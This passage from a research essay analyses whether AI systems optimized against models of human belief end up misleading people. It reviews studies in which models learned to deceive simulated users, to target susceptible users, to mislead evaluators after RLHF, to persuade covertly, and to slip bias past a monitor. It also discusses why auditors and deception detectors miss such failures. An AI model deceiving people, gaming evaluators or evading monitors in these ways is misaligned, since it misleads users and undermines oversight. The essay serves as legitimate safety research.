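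Abdulhai and colleagues also gave eight existing models different instructions in the house task. Five of the eight had a higher misalignment score when told to be honest than when told to lie. The instruction-tuned Llama 70B had the largest difference, scoring 0.75 when told to be honest and 0.47 when told to lie. Abdulhai and colleagues suggest that safety training makes some models resist an instruction to lie, and that models told to be honest add so many caveats that they confuse the buyer. Both explanations are possible, but an estimator that misreads these conversations would produce the same pattern. Abdulhai and colleagues trained the seller on this same task.

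### Simulated users and real ones

How much the trained seller's score would change with real buyers depends on how much the simulated buyer differs from them. *Measuring and Mitigating the Distributional Gap Between Real and Simulated User Behaviors* (2026) evaluated 24 simulators based on language models in other settings, coding and writing tasks, and found a large gap between their range of behaviour and that of real users. The simulators missed some common behaviours and invented others. Combining pairs with complementary weaknesses was a first step towards closing the gap.

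In *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, simulated customers differed from real ones in manner as well as in cooperativeness. They were wordier and uniformly polite, and they used less accusatory language than real customers, some of whom said things like "This is ridiculous". GPT-4o, as a simulated customer, expressed uncertainty in 14.6 per cent of its turns, twice the human rate of 7.3 per cent. *Human vs. Agent in Task-Oriented Conversations* (2025) collected conversations from people and simulated users under almost identical conditions, and reports both similarities and significant differences.

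A simulator can have an unrealistic style and still form realistic beliefs, so these results don't give a value for model error. They also come from ordinary conversations with assistants that nobody had trained against the simulators. They therefore show that models of users are wrong about the base distribution, as the argument assumes, but not how much worse the errors become under optimization pressure.

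In a 2024 experiment, Marcus Williams, Micah Carroll and colleagues trained language models to win approval from simulated users in settings such as therapy-like conversations and help with bookings. The models learned to manipulate and deceive the users to get good feedback. When only 2 per cent of the simulated users were susceptible to such tactics, the models learned to identify and target those users while behaving appropriately with everyone else.

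This is strong evidence that training can find a weakness in a small fraction of users. But Williams and colleagues simulated the susceptible users and designed their susceptibility, so the experiment doesn't show that real people would respond to the same tactics, or that a belief model would fail to detect them.

### Steering people with a learned model of their choices

An older experiment did include real people at the last step. In *Adversarial vulnerabilities of human decision-making*, Dezfouli, Nock and Dayan (2020) used a model fitted to some people's choices to train an AI to steer other people's choices.

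Participants repeatedly chose between two squares on a screen. Before each choice, the AI, which Dezfouli and colleagues call the adversary, decided whether each square would earn a reward. After the choice, a smiley or a sad face showed whether the participant had earned one. The AI aimed to make people prefer one of the squares, the target. It had to assign exactly 25 rewards to each square over the task, so it couldn't simply reward the target more often.

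Dezfouli and colleagues first fitted a neural network to the choices of 484 people who had played without an adversary. They then trained the adversary against this network instead of real participants, because training would have needed far too many rounds with people. Finally, they tested the adversary on 157 new participants, who chose the target 70 per cent of the time. Both options carried the same number of rewards, so equal preference would have produced a figure of 50 per cent.

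The adversary tended to assign rewards to the target square when the participant was about to choose it, and to the other square when the participant was not about to choose that one. Participants therefore received most of the target's rewards but few of the other square's. Every face they saw accurately showed whether their choice had earned a reward. This resembles a seller misleading a buyer with a selection of true facts, although Dezfouli and colleagues recorded what participants chose, not what they believed about the squares.

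The adversary achieved 76.4 per cent against the fitted network. The model predicted a shift of 26.4 percentage points, but people shifted by 20, about three quarters as much. Dezfouli and colleagues point out that the people used to fit the model may have differed from those who took the test. The optimizer's curse would also produce a shortfall, because the adversary had learned whatever worked best on the network, including anything that worked only there.

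A similar comparison used simulated learners that followed a known rule, called Q-learning. The adversary achieved 73.8 per cent against a network fitted to those learners and 73.4 per cent against the learners themselves. The network could model these learners almost exactly, and its prediction stayed close to the actual result even after the adversary was optimized against it. The prediction was less accurate for people, as one would expect if model error causes part of the shortfall, though two comparisons are thin evidence for this.

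This adversary tried to produce a large effect, and the model overstated its success. A system trained to avoid misleading people tries to cause little false belief, so the same error would make it look more honest than it is. The experiment also gives a reason to doubt that people are too varied for such optimization to work, because a model fitted to a few hundred other people was accurate enough to steer new participants.

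Dezfouli and colleagues also steered people in a task that required suppressing responses and in a game of social exchange. They trained one adversary in the game to produce fair outcomes, so the method is not limited to harmful goals. In *Attractor Inversion*, George, Iyer and colleagues have since replaced the opaque network with a very small one that researchers can inspect, aiming to detect reward schedules that covertly steer people.

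### Training on human approval

Models can also be optimized against human evaluators. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) compared small language models before and after RLHF. In one task, a model answered a question about a long story by choosing between two options and arguing for its choice. In the other, a model wrote a program to solve a coding problem. Evaluators had three minutes to judge whether an answer was correct and ten minutes to judge a program. Thirty-five people evaluated answers and 10 evaluated programs, and they earned more for correct judgements.

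For the questions, Wen and colleagues used two reward models in separate runs. One was trained on human judgements of arguments in this kind of task, and the other on the general preferences of users of a public chatbot-comparison site.

| Task and reward | Rise in approval, percentage points | Wrong outputs accepted before RLHF | Wrong outputs accepted after RLHF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, task-specific reward | 6.0 | 41.0% | 65.1% |
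| Questions, general reward | 9.4 | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programs | 14.3 | 29.6% | 47.9% |

Approval rose in every setting, while correctness hardly changed. The last two columns cover only problems that the model got wrong both before and after training, so they show how convincing its errors were each time. The evaluators did not put in less effort after training. They used the full three minutes on the questions in both conditions, and spent an average of 558 seconds on programs from the trained model, compared with 540 before training.

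The programming reward was an explicit, if crude, model of the evaluators. In a pilot study, Wen and colleagues noticed that evaluators usually ran two or three simple tests on a program, so the researchers rewarded the AI whenever its program passed the two simplest tests in the dataset. This reward had a correlation of 0.59 with real evaluators' judgements, almost as high as the 0.63 between one evaluator and another.

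Training against it produced programs that were harder to read, with fewer helper functions and more complex control flow, so evaluators had to rely on tests. Many of the incorrect programs passed every test the evaluators wrote, although the model had never seen those tests. In one example, the evaluator caught the error in the untrained model's program, which passed 58.3 per cent of the dataset's tests, but missed the error in the trained model's program, which passed only 26.8 per cent.

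The reward predicted, often correctly, that the evaluators would approve a wrong program, so it did not fail by mispredicting them. A belief model with the same knowledge could have flagged the false belief if it also had access to the truth. The experiment therefore supports the claim that optimization finds outputs people are wrong about, but not the broader claim that it finds outputs for which a belief model is wrong about people.

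Wen and colleagues call the effect unintended because they did not instruct the models to mislead. They also tested a detector trained on a model's internal activations. It worked almost perfectly on a model that other researchers had deliberately trained to write flawed code, but did little better than chance on theirs. This result is relevant to proposals to look for dishonesty inside the AI instead of using a belief model.

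### A dispute over the evidence

Part of this evidence is now in doubt. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026), in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, examined the code and found that training had cut the stories off after a few hundred tokens (word fragments), though the stories averaged about 5,000. They estimate that 86 to 88 per cent of the shortened stories no longer contained enough information to answer the question. The reward models never received the story, only the question, the two options and the argument.

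A model in this position can't learn to answer correctly, and a reward model without access to the story can't reward it for being right. The model can only learn to sound convincing. In reruns of the original setup, Chandna and colleagues found that the trained models gave the same letter as their answer about 98 per cent of the time, whatever the question.

They then repeated the training with the general reward, but gave both the model and the reward model the full story. They also switched to a newer model and had it reason step by step before answering. Accuracy rose from 49 to 72 per cent, whereas the original experiment had found no gain. When they cut the stories short again and withheld them from the reward model, but kept the other changes, accuracy stayed close to chance, though it no longer fell as the reward rose. So the missing text explains most of the difference in accuracy,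 and something else in the original setup contributed to the decline.

The original study's first author replied that human judges in earlier work had also lacked the full story. Chandna and colleagues answered that those judges had other aids, and that the published paper doesn't mention the restriction. For the programming task, they found that about a third of the problem descriptions had been cut short, and that a tight limit on program length may have encouraged dense, unreadable code. They did not retrain the programming model or the model with the task-specific reward, or repeat the study with human evaluators.

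I find the criticism of the question-answering results persuasive. The evaluators did accept more wrong answers after training, but the training was not typical of RLHF, so the size of the increase is weak evidence about ordinary systems. The result is still informative about training in which the reward cannot reflect whether an answer is true. When the reward could reflect this, telling the truth was the easier way to earn it, as in the earlier example where an accurate message scores higher than any message that exploits a blind spot. The criticism weakens the programming result less, but that result comes from a single model and ten evaluators.

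Chandna and colleagues accept that optimizing for human feedback creates an incentive to mislead people. They say this has already happened in deployed products that learned from users' reactions, but they distinguish those reactions from the judgements of paid annotators. Users reward what pleases them at the time, while annotators at least have instructions to check.

Abdulhai and colleagues also compared models before and after instruction tuning, which includes RLHF or similar methods. Llama 70B's score rose from 0.20 to 0.67 in the house task and fell from 0.52 to 0.33 in the nutrition task. These results fit the idea that such training increases deception when a false belief helps the task and reduces it otherwise. But the comparison relies on the same estimator as their other results, and they suggest that the base model may have been too weak to act strategically.

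### Persuasion and accuracy

In 2025, Kobi Hackenburg and colleagues published a study of persuasion in which almost 77,000 people in the UK discussed political issues with 19 language models. The researchers also checked the accuracy of more than 466,000 claims that the models made. The methods that made the models more persuasive tended to make their claims less accurate.

One of those methods closely resembles best-of-$n$ sampling. A reward model learned from earlier conversations which replies persuaded people, and the system sent the reply it rated most persuasive out of several candidates. This method optimizes against a learned model of how people change their minds, and the experiment then tests the results on people.

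The outcome measured was agreement with a political position, which is usually neither true nor false, so the shift in agreement doesn't measure a rise in false beliefs. The false claims may also have been a side effect, because the most persuasive conversations contained many factual claims, and a model that makes more claims per message may make more mistakes even if the mistakes aren't what persuades people. Even so, a developer who optimizes for persuasion can't assume that accuracy will stay the same, and a belief model tested on the earlier, more accurate replies would receive a different mix of messages.

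### Images that fool networks and, slightly, people

Computer vision offers striking examples of how optimization can find a learned model's errors. A slight change that looks like noise can make a neural network confidently label a photograph of an elephant as a clock. Researchers find these changes by searching for small pixel adjustments that raise the network's score for the wrong label.

*Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception* (Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues, 2023) tested in several experiments whether people are immune to such changes, as most researchers had long assumed. In one, 38 people saw altered photographs very briefly and chose between two labels. Their error rate was 4 to 9 percentage points higher than with control photographs, to which the same alteration had been added upside down.

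In three further experiments, with nearly 400 people each, participants had unlimited time. They saw two altered versions of the same photograph and were asked which looked more like, say, a cat, even when the photograph showed something else. They chose the version the networks scored higher for that category more often than chance, by roughly 3 to 7 percentage points. The bias grew with the size of the alteration, but even small alterations produced it.

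Earlier evidence of this kind was weaker than it looked. *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?* (2020) re-examined a study in which people had often agreed with a network's odd labels for artificial images. The agreement depended on which other labels people could choose from. For example, the network labelled an image containing a fluorescent orange curve a volcano. "Volcano" was a less obvious guess when the other options were a lighter, a missile and a table lamp, which share the same superficial feature. With controls of this kind, agreement fell to near chance. Veerabadran and colleagues avoid the problem by comparing two versions of the same photograph.

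If someone had used the vision network as a belief model, to predict what people would think a picture showed, it would have predicted that people would see a clock in the altered elephant picture. Nearly all of them saw an elephant. This error is in the safe direction, because the predicted false belief doesn't occur. A blind spot would be a picture that people misread but that the network predicts they will read correctly, and these experiments did not search for one. They also tested what people see at a glance, which may have little to do with what a patient concludes from two pages about a medicine.

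### Which parts of the claim these experiments test

None of the experiments above fully tests the claim that when an AI is optimized against a model of human belief, people end up with false beliefs that the model doesn't predict. A full test would need a belief model whose accuracy on ordinary outputs is known, an AI optimized against that model, and a measurement of what real people believe after seeing its outputs.

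| Work | Model of people | Measurement on real people | Bearing on the claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abdulhai and colleagues | Estimator of a simulated buyer's beliefs | Ratings of 60 conversations, none reported for the trained seller | Closest to the full claim, but without real listeners |
| Dezfouli and colleagues | Network fitted to 484 people's choices | Choices of 157 new people | One link: predictions overstate results after optimization |
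| Wen and colleagues | Learned rewards and two simple tests | Judgements of 45 evaluators | One link: training can find what evaluators miss |
| Hackenburg and colleagues | Learned predictor of persuasion | Political attitudes of almost 77,000 people | One link: accuracy can fall as persuasion rises |
| *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* | Simulated customers | Behaviour of real customers | One link: models of users err on ordinary conversations |
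| Veerabadran and colleagues | Vision networks | Choices between images | Analogy |

The experiment by Williams and colleagues also tests one link. It shows that training can lead a model to single out a small group of susceptible users, but the users were simulated.

The missing test would not be expensive. A researcher could have 150 real buyers talk to the seller that scored 0.11 and another 150 talk to the instruction-tuned seller, and ask all of them about the five features before and after the conversation. If real buyers vary about as much as the simulated ones did, the standard error on the difference between the two groups would be around 0.02, small enough to show whether most of the improvement holds with real buyers. The test would be less informative about rare failures. Even if the trained seller badly misled none of its 150 buyers, it could still be badly misleading up to about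 2 per cent of buyers in general.

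## Why these failures can go unseen

A developer who skips that test will still have an automated audit, complaints from users, a validation study, and sales or approval figures. An AI can mislead people while all four look normal. If an AI breaches the guarantee and no routine check detects it, the breach is called a silent failure.

### Audits that share the filter's blind spots

An audit that uses the same belief model as the filter will miss the same deceptions. A separate model helps only to the extent that it makes different mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that when two language models are both wrong, they tend to give the same wrong answer. This happened more often between models that shared a developer or architecture, and between more accurate models. Upgrading both the filter and the auditor could therefore make their remaining mistakes more alike.

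Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, measured this for ten AI judges, which are language models that grade other models' outputs. The average correlation between two judges' errors was 0.21. The standard formula for $n$ equally correlated errors then gives

$$\frac{n}{1 + (n-1)\rho} = \frac{10}{1 + 9 \times 0.21} \approx 3.5,$$

so the ten judges provide about as much information as 3.5 independent ones. Adding more judges of the same kind could never raise this figure above $1/0.21$, or about 4.8. In up to 28 per cent of their comparisons, Hossain and colleagues found that one system looked significantly better than another only if they ignored the shared errors.

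Suppose the filter and the auditor each miss one misleading message per 1,000 messages. If their errors are independent, both miss the same one once in a million messages. With a correlation of 0.21 between their errors, both miss the same one about once in 4,700 messages, because the auditor overlooks 21 per cent of what gets past the filter. The audit is still worth having, but it cuts the failures to about a fifth instead of a thousandth.

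Choosing a different kind of judge may not help much either. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) compared language models with another type of automated judge, and the language models repeated nearly all of one such judge's confident errors. The paper lists several possible causes, including similar training and human graders' unstated conventions, but its data can't show which are responsible. None of these studies tested predictions of what readers believe, so the errors of two belief models could be more or less correlated than the errors measured here.

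An auditor could also look for manipulative language instead of predicting beliefs. *The Hidden Puppet Master* (Shen, Luvsanchultem and colleagues, 2026) describes a study in which 1,035 people discussed everyday questions with GPT-4o, which in some conditions had a hidden aim, such as selling something or making the user more dependent on it. Participants rated a related statement from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation. The researchers applied nine automated measures of manipulation and persuasion from earlier work. Eight did not correlate significantly with how far people's ratings moved, and the ninth, a score for overall persuasiveness, had a correlation of only 0.14. Language models that predicted the new rating directly did better, at 0.38 to 0.46, but the best of them was still wrong by 14 points on average. Shen and colleagues note that the detectors may be good at identifying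 manipulative tactics. But the tactics they detect may not change anyone's mind, and they can miss subtle steering that does.

### People who don't notice

People complain about a false belief only if they realize it is false and that the AI gave it to them. *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views* (Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues, 2023) describes an experiment in which 1,506 people wrote a short post about whether social media is good for society. Two thirds of them had a writing assistant, based on the early large language model GPT-3, that the researchers had set up to argue for one side. Afterwards, 45 per cent of those with the favourable assistant said social media is good for society, compared with 35 per cent of those who wrote alone. The critical assistant shifted opinions by a similar amount in the other direction.

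Few participants noticed how one-sided the assistant was, although independent raters judged that 86 per cent of its full-sentence suggestions supported the intended side. Only 10 per cent of the participants who agreed with the assistant said its suggestions were unbalanced, compared with 30 per cent of those who disagreed with it.

The participants' answers about influence are harder to interpret. About 34 per cent of those who agreed with the assistant, and 20 per cent of those who disagreed, said it had inspired or changed their argument. But the average effect was modest, so many who denied being influenced may have been right.

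People may also misremember their earlier opinions. At the end of the study, Jakesch and colleagues asked participants what they had thought before the task, and the answers differed by 14 per cent of a standard deviation depending on which assistant they had used. Someone who misremembers their old opinion in this way has less of a change to notice. An auditor who asks people afterwards what they used to believe will get the prior $b_i^0$ slightly wrong.

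Sterling Williams-Ceci and colleagues followed this up in 2026 with two preregistered experiments on 2,582 people, in *Biased AI Writing Assistants Shift Users’ Attitudes on Societal Issues*. Attitudes again moved towards the assistant's position, and most participants were unaware of the bias and of its influence. Warning them about the bias, before or after they wrote, did not reduce the effect. These experiments concern opinions, which people can't check the way they can check whether a house has a garage, so influence may be harder to notice here than a factual error.

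In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026) let 2,012 frequent readers of e-books choose one that they would actually receive, using either a search engine or a chatbot based on one of five recent models. The researchers had randomly designated a fifth of the books as sponsored.

| How people chose a book | Chose a sponsored book | Reported noticing any bias |
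|---|---|---|
| Chatbot told to promote sponsored books | 61.2% | 22.3% |
| Chatbot also told to hide its intent | 40.7% | 14.6% |

When a search engine placed sponsored books near the top, 22.4 per cent of people chose one. Measured against that baseline, hiding its intent cut the chatbot's effect by about half. Suppose that everyone who notices bias complains, and that training rewards sales and penalizes complaints. Training would then favour the concealed style only if the penalty for a complaint exceeded the reward for about 2.7 sales. A company that cares a great deal about complaints could therefore end up with the chatbot whose bias fewer people notice.

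People who don't object to an AI's distortions are sometimes aware of them. In *How AI Writing Assistance Distorts Perceptions of AI Users and Their Opinions* (2026), 669 people could edit paragraphs that an AI had written to express their views. Warning some of them that AI can distort writing did not make them edit more, or change how often they preferred the AI's version to their own. The paper concludes that ignorance of the risk probably doesn't explain the preference, and some people may accept distortion in exchange for clearer prose. But the warning was general, so writers could still have missed specific errors.

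### Validation on ordinary outputs

A developer who doesn't want to rely on complaints can test the belief model on people. In the example with 10,000 messages, ten of them blind spots, suppose researchers draw 500 messages at random and compare the model's predictions with what readers come to believe. The sample contains no blind spot with probability $0.999^{500}$, or 61 per cent, in which case the measured error is zero. If it contains one, the average error is 0.8 / 500 = 0.0016, so the model still looks very accurate.

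A careful researcher would notice that one message in this idealized example because every other error is zero. Real predictions are at least slightly wrong about almost everyone. In Shen and colleagues' study, GPT-4o's average error was 0.14 on a scale from 0 to 1. Replacing one error of that size with an error of 0.8 would raise the average over 500 messages by about 0.0013, while chance alone would typically move it by about 0.006. Even a researcher who noticed the large error might assume that the reader had misunderstood the question.

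If a check of 500 ordinary messages finds no blind spots, we can be 95 per cent confident that blind spots make up less than 0.6 per cent of such messages. But if the rate were 0.6 per cent and blind spots earned the highest rewards, an AI that sends the highest-reward draft out of 1,000 would almost always send a blind spot.

Which messages the researchers test matters more here than how many. If they instead sampled five messages from an AI that sends the best of 1,000 drafts, the sample would include a blind spot more than 99 per cent of the time, even at the original rate of one in 1,000. But developers who want to use the belief model in training naturally validate it first, before any optimized messages exist.

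### Metrics that improve as people are misled

Developers often track one main figure, such as sales or approval. In the earlier version of the example, accurate messages lower the buyer's misbelief by up to 0.2, and more informative ones earn more. Suppose accurate messages earn rewards from 0 to 1, and a blind spot earns 2. The developer can see every column in this table except the last.

| Drafts | Average reward | Breaches found by the filter | Predicted change in misbelief | Real change in misbelief |
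|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0 | −0.10 | −0.10 |
| 13 | 0.94 | 0 | −0.18 | −0.17 |
| 100 | 1.09 | 0 | −0.18 | −0.10 |
| 1,000 | 1.63 | 0 | −0.07 | +0.43 |

As the number of drafts increases from 13 to 1,000, the reward rises by almost three quarters, while buyers go from better informed to badly misled on average. The predicted benefit to buyers falls from 0.18 to 0.07, and an attentive developer might ask why. But the prediction is still positive, and I suspect most companies would accept a smaller benefit to buyers in return for that many extra sales.

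The results of Wen and colleagues show the same pattern, with approval rising after training while correctness hardly changed, though the later criticism applies to some of them. Satisfaction surveys can be just as unhelpful. In the book experiment, people rated the chatbots more highly than the search engine. Persuasion probably didn't cause the difference, because a chatbot that described the books neutrally also got higher ratings, but the ratings didn't reveal the persuasion either. When offered a dollar in exchange for their book, people were about as likely to keep the book whether or not the chatbot had tried to persuade them.

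### Reporting what a human would believe

Applying a belief-relative guarantee also requires knowing what is true, and a developer who can't establish this may be tempted to ask the AI. Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021), in *Eliciting latent knowledge*, describe how the AI's answers could be wrong without failing any test. In their example, an AI protects a diamond in a vault by operating machinery too complicated for people to follow. A predictive model forecasts what the vault's camera will show under each plan, and people judge the plans by that forecast. A plan that puts a picture of the diamond in front of the camera would look as good as one that keeps the diamond safe. But to forecast the picture correctly, the model must in some sense represent the tampering. The problem is to extract that information by training a "reporter", an added part of the model that answers questions such as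 whether the diamond is still there.

People can supply training answers only for situations they understand. Two very different reporters fit those answers equally well:

- A **direct translator** puts what the predictive model knows into human terms.
- A **human simulator** works out what a person would conclude from the video, and gives that as its answer.

An honest reporter, which answers from the AI's own information, and a human simulator, which answers as a person would, agree whenever the person would be right. They differ when the person would be fooled, and in those cases nobody has reliable answers to train or test on. If the people who provide the training answers sometimes make mistakes, the human simulator fits the data better because it reproduces those mistakes.

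Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026) turn this argument into theorems in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*. They use the term "evaluation simulator" for an agent that gives the answer its evaluator would consider true. For example, suppose an engineer labels code as correct or incorrect, and every label in the training data is right. An AI trained on these labels may learn to predict either whether code is correct or what the engineer would say. If the code has a flaw too subtle for the engineer to notice, only an AI that learned to predict correctness would give the right answer.

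One theorem covers an evaluator who is always right in training but wrong in some other situation. If the training method does not distinguish between agents that perform optimally in training, it may produce an evaluation simulator. A second theorem covers evaluators who make mistakes in training that the agent can learn to predict, in which case every fully capable agent becomes an evaluation simulator. The first theorem does not give a probability for its outcome, and real training methods are biased, for instance towards some kinds of internal computation over others. Those biases might favour honesty, but nobody can confirm this from answers that people can grade.

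Researchers have tried to make training distinguish between the two reporters. The Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* discuss rewarding a reporter whose answers depend more on the predictive model's internal state, since a human simulator uses little of it. The counterexample is a reporter that uses the internal state as a source of random numbers to pick one of the situations a person would consider possible. In *Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026), the model instead learns during training to answer for evaluators with varying levels of oversight, and in use it answers for an ideal one. This depends on the model generalizing correctly to an evaluator who never graded it.

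A human simulator would undermine the guarantee even if the belief model were perfect. Suppose the seller falsely claims that the house has a garage, which raises the buyer's belief from 0.5 to 0.9, as the model predicts. Real misbelief rises by 0.4. But if the developer takes the truth value $s$ from a human simulator, which outputs what a person in the buyer's position would believe, $s$ is 1 instead of 0. The calculated misbelief then falls from 0.5 to 0.1, and a more convincing lie would get a better score. Somebody can check whether a house has a garage, but the developer may have nothing better than the AI's answer about the long-term safety of a new medicine.

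### Labelling deception inside the AI

One might avoid all these difficulties by directly detecting an AI's intent to deceive. To test such a detector, researchers need examples they can confidently label as deceptive or honest. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025) argue in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* that researchers don't yet have enough such examples.

Researchers trained a model to summarize loan applications. Training rewarded it for favouring applicants of certain nationalities, while a monitor penalized any mention of nationality. The model learned to describe the disfavoured applicants in more critical language, which the monitor did not catch. It may have planned to conceal its reasons, or it may only have acquired a habit of writing that way, much as an opossum plays dead without thinking about what its predator believes. Researchers can't tell which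 from the summaries alone, so they would have to change the circumstances and see whether the model adapts.

Role-play is another source of doubt. In one test, a model plays a guard at a secret facility who must tell the President whether there has been a breach. Gemini 2.5 Pro replied that everything was secure and described its rigid posture and steady voice. The test would count this as dishonest, but the model may have been writing fiction. When Smith and colleagues asked several models whether such prompts were likely to occur in real use, the larger and newer ones mostly said no.

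In a third case, a user says that the right answer to a multiple-choice question will help them build a biological weapon, and asks for a single letter. Gemma 3, a smaller Google model, often gave a wrong letter and then explained that it was trying to disrupt the user's plan. If responses were labeled by the letter alone, this would count as deception, even though the model told the user what it was doing. A prompt can also change what a model apparently believes. When Gemini was told that it was Qwen, another company's model, it kept saying so even under questioning, so it may not have been lying.

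Some models write out their reasoning before they answer. If that reasoning includes an explicit plan to deceive someone, the answer is easy to label as deceptive. But a detector tested only on such cases may detect only deception that the model has put into words. Smith and colleagues expect that future models may be able to deceive people without writing out a plan.

A belief-relative guarantee depends on the truth and the reader's belief instead of these labels, but both are also missing from a transcript.

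### When failures come to light

People usually discover that a belief is false soon after they act on it, if they see the result. The buyer who expects many bedrooms finds out when they visit the house. In the property experiment, a real seller would have found out when the developer started building, but only after signing the contract. But a patient who wrongly believes that a medicine is safe with alcohol may fall ill and blame the food. A buyer who wrongly believes that a house has no garage may never visit it, and so never find out.

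Suppose two falsehoods each mislead 1,000 people. Each week, half of the people who still believe the first falsehood discover the truth, compared with 1 per cent of those who still believe the second. After four weeks, about 938 people have discovered the first falsehood and 39 have discovered the second. If one in ten of them complains, the developer receives about 94 complaints about the first and four about the second, although both misled the same number of people. After a year, about 590 people still believe the second. If the developer fixes whatever attracts the most complaints, the falsehoods that remain will mostly be those that people take a long time to discover.

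Little of the evidence on AI persuasion shows how long false beliefs last. Shen and colleagues measured beliefs only immediately after the conversation. They cite a 2024 study by Thomas Costello and colleagues that shows conversations with an AI can have a lasting effect, though in that case the effect was beneficial because it reduced belief in conspiracy theories.

Discovery doesn't always change people's decisions. In the groups that had talked to a persuasive chatbot, between 30 and 39 per cent of participants kept their book instead of taking the dollar. After Salvi and colleagues told them which books were sponsored, that share fell by only about 5 percentage points. Perhaps most of those who kept their book liked it.

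People can also discover a deception by comparing what they were told. CICERO told Germany one thing and England another, so the two players could have exposed it by showing each other their messages. Comparing messages works less well when the AI misleads everyone in the same way, as it would if strong optimization led it to send every buyer the same message. The buyers would all agree and might take this as confirmation, although once one of them learned the truth, that person could warn the rest. If the AI misleads only a few susceptible people, as in the experiment by Williams and colleagues, most of the others will truthfully say that it treated them well.

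Records let people check a claim long after it was made. Friedl and colleagues give the example of Neptune, which astronomers inferred from irregularities in the orbit of Uranus, but which nobody knowingly observed until Johann Galle saw it through a telescope in September 1846. If an AI makes a claim today about a drug's long-term effects, people may likewise be able to check it in ten years, provided someone has kept the conversation and recorded what the patient believed. Chandna and colleagues could examine the code from Wen and colleagues' experiment, which let them discover two years after publication that story text was missing. But a record helps only if it contains the relevant fact. An agent that discards its error messages, for example, leaves the same log as one that honestly stopped early.

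## Safety margins and limits on optimization

A developer may never learn that a guarantee has failed, but can try to make failure less likely by building in a safety margin. Some margins tighten the rule that an output has to pass, and others limit how strongly anyone may optimize the AI. All of them require the developer to know something about the belief model's errors, and they all make the AI less useful.

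### A stricter tolerance

Suppose a developer wants to promise that no output raises a reader's misbelief by more than $L$. By the error bound, the real rise is at most $\tau + e_i(a) + e_i^0$. If the two errors never add up to more than $E$ on any output, it is enough to set

$$\tau = L - E.$$

If the promise is 0.2 and each error is at most 0.05, the tolerance is 0.1. Lang and colleagues' robustness theorem also derives a limit on harm from a limit on model error, but its constants are too large for this purpose.

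The tolerance can't usefully go below zero. The rule applies to every proposition on the list, and a message about the garage usually doesn't change the buyer's belief about the basement. A negative tolerance would block that message because it doesn't reduce the buyer's misbelief about the basement, and it would block silence for the same reason. So $E$ can't exceed $L$. A developer who promises that misbelief never rises by more than 0.2 can allow for model errors of at most 0.2.

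Existing belief models probably make larger errors than that. In the study by Shen and colleagues, the best model's average error was 0.14. If the errors are normally distributed, one in a hundred exceeds 0.45. Some of this error is noise in people's ratings, but a guarantee with $L$ at 0.45 would have little value.

A developer might instead choose a margin that covers 99.9 per cent of the errors measured on ordinary outputs. In the example with 10,000 messages, the model predicts 9,990 exactly, so that margin is zero. The ten blind spots have a predicted rise of zero, so they pass even the strictest usable tolerance. A stricter tolerance therefore guards against small errors that affect many outputs, such as a slight underestimate of how much readers trust the AI, but not against large errors on a few outputs.

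It also blocks more honest messages, such as the true test report to the feverish patient, which any tolerance below 0.13 forbids.

### Using several belief models

If nobody knows which belief model is right, a developer can check each output against several plausible models and use the highest misbelief that any of them predicts. For example, if the limit on a reader's misbelief after the message is 0.20, an output passes only if every model predicts 0.20 or less.

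| Message | Model 1 | Model 2 | Model 3 | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.05 | 0.08 | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| B | 0.12 | 0.13 | 0.15 | 0.15 |

A rule that uses only Model 1 permits both messages and ranks A above B. The worst-case rule permits only B. The three predictions average 0.14 for A and 0.13 for B, so a rule based on the average would permit both. A rule based on the median would rank A above B.

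The worst-case rule's guarantee holds if, for every output, at least one model does not underestimate the reader's misbelief. This can be a different model for each output, so no single model has to be right about every output.

Whether B is the better choice depends on what the models represent. If they are rival theories about all readers, choosing A risks misleading everyone. But they might instead describe three kinds of reader, who make up 60, 35 and 5 per cent of the audience. Average misbelief is then 0.07 with A and 0.13 with B. In that case the rule makes most readers somewhat worse off to protect 5 per cent of them, which may be right if the product is a medicine but excessive if it is a sofa.

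The rule fails if all the models share a blind spot. Suppose that all three models treat bathrooms and bedrooms as independent. They predict 0.04, 0.05 and 0.06 for a third message, the true remark about bathrooms, but the buyer's real misbelief about bedrooms is 0.7. The worst-case rule permits this message and ranks it above B. If a second model catches eight of the ten blind spots in the 10,000-message example, an AI needs 5,000 drafts instead of 1,000 for a 63 per cent chance of sending one of the other two.

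Adding more models to avoid shared blind spots leads to the opposite failure, in which the rule blocks too much. Suppose one model describes a trusting buyer, whose belief in whatever the seller claims rises from 0.5 to 0.9, and another describes a suspicious buyer, whose belief falls to 0.1. The rule blocks true claims because they leave the suspicious buyer with a misbelief of 0.9, and it blocks false claims because they do the same to the trusting buyer. Silence leaves both buyers at 0.5, which is also over the limit. If the limit applied to the rise in misbelief instead, only silence would be allowed, and adding a model of a buyer who draws conclusions from silence could rule that out too.

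Someone therefore has to decide which models of human belief are plausible. Data on real readers can rule out some of them, but most of the data come from ordinary outputs, where models with and without a blind spot make almost the same predictions.

### Experiments with ensembles of reward models

Nobody seems to have tested worst-case rules on belief models, but several groups have tested them on reward models. An ensemble is a set of models that score the same outputs.

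Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023) report the most favourable results, in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*. They used a large reward model in place of people and trained five much smaller ones on its judgements, with different random seeds. In some runs they reversed a quarter of the judgements to imitate disagreement among human annotators. They selected the best of up to 12,500 drafts. With the noisy judgements, the true score eventually fell when they used the average of the five rewards, but not when they used the lowest reward or subtracted a penalty for disagreement among the five models. All three rules gave better final results than a single reward model, by up to about 75 per cent.

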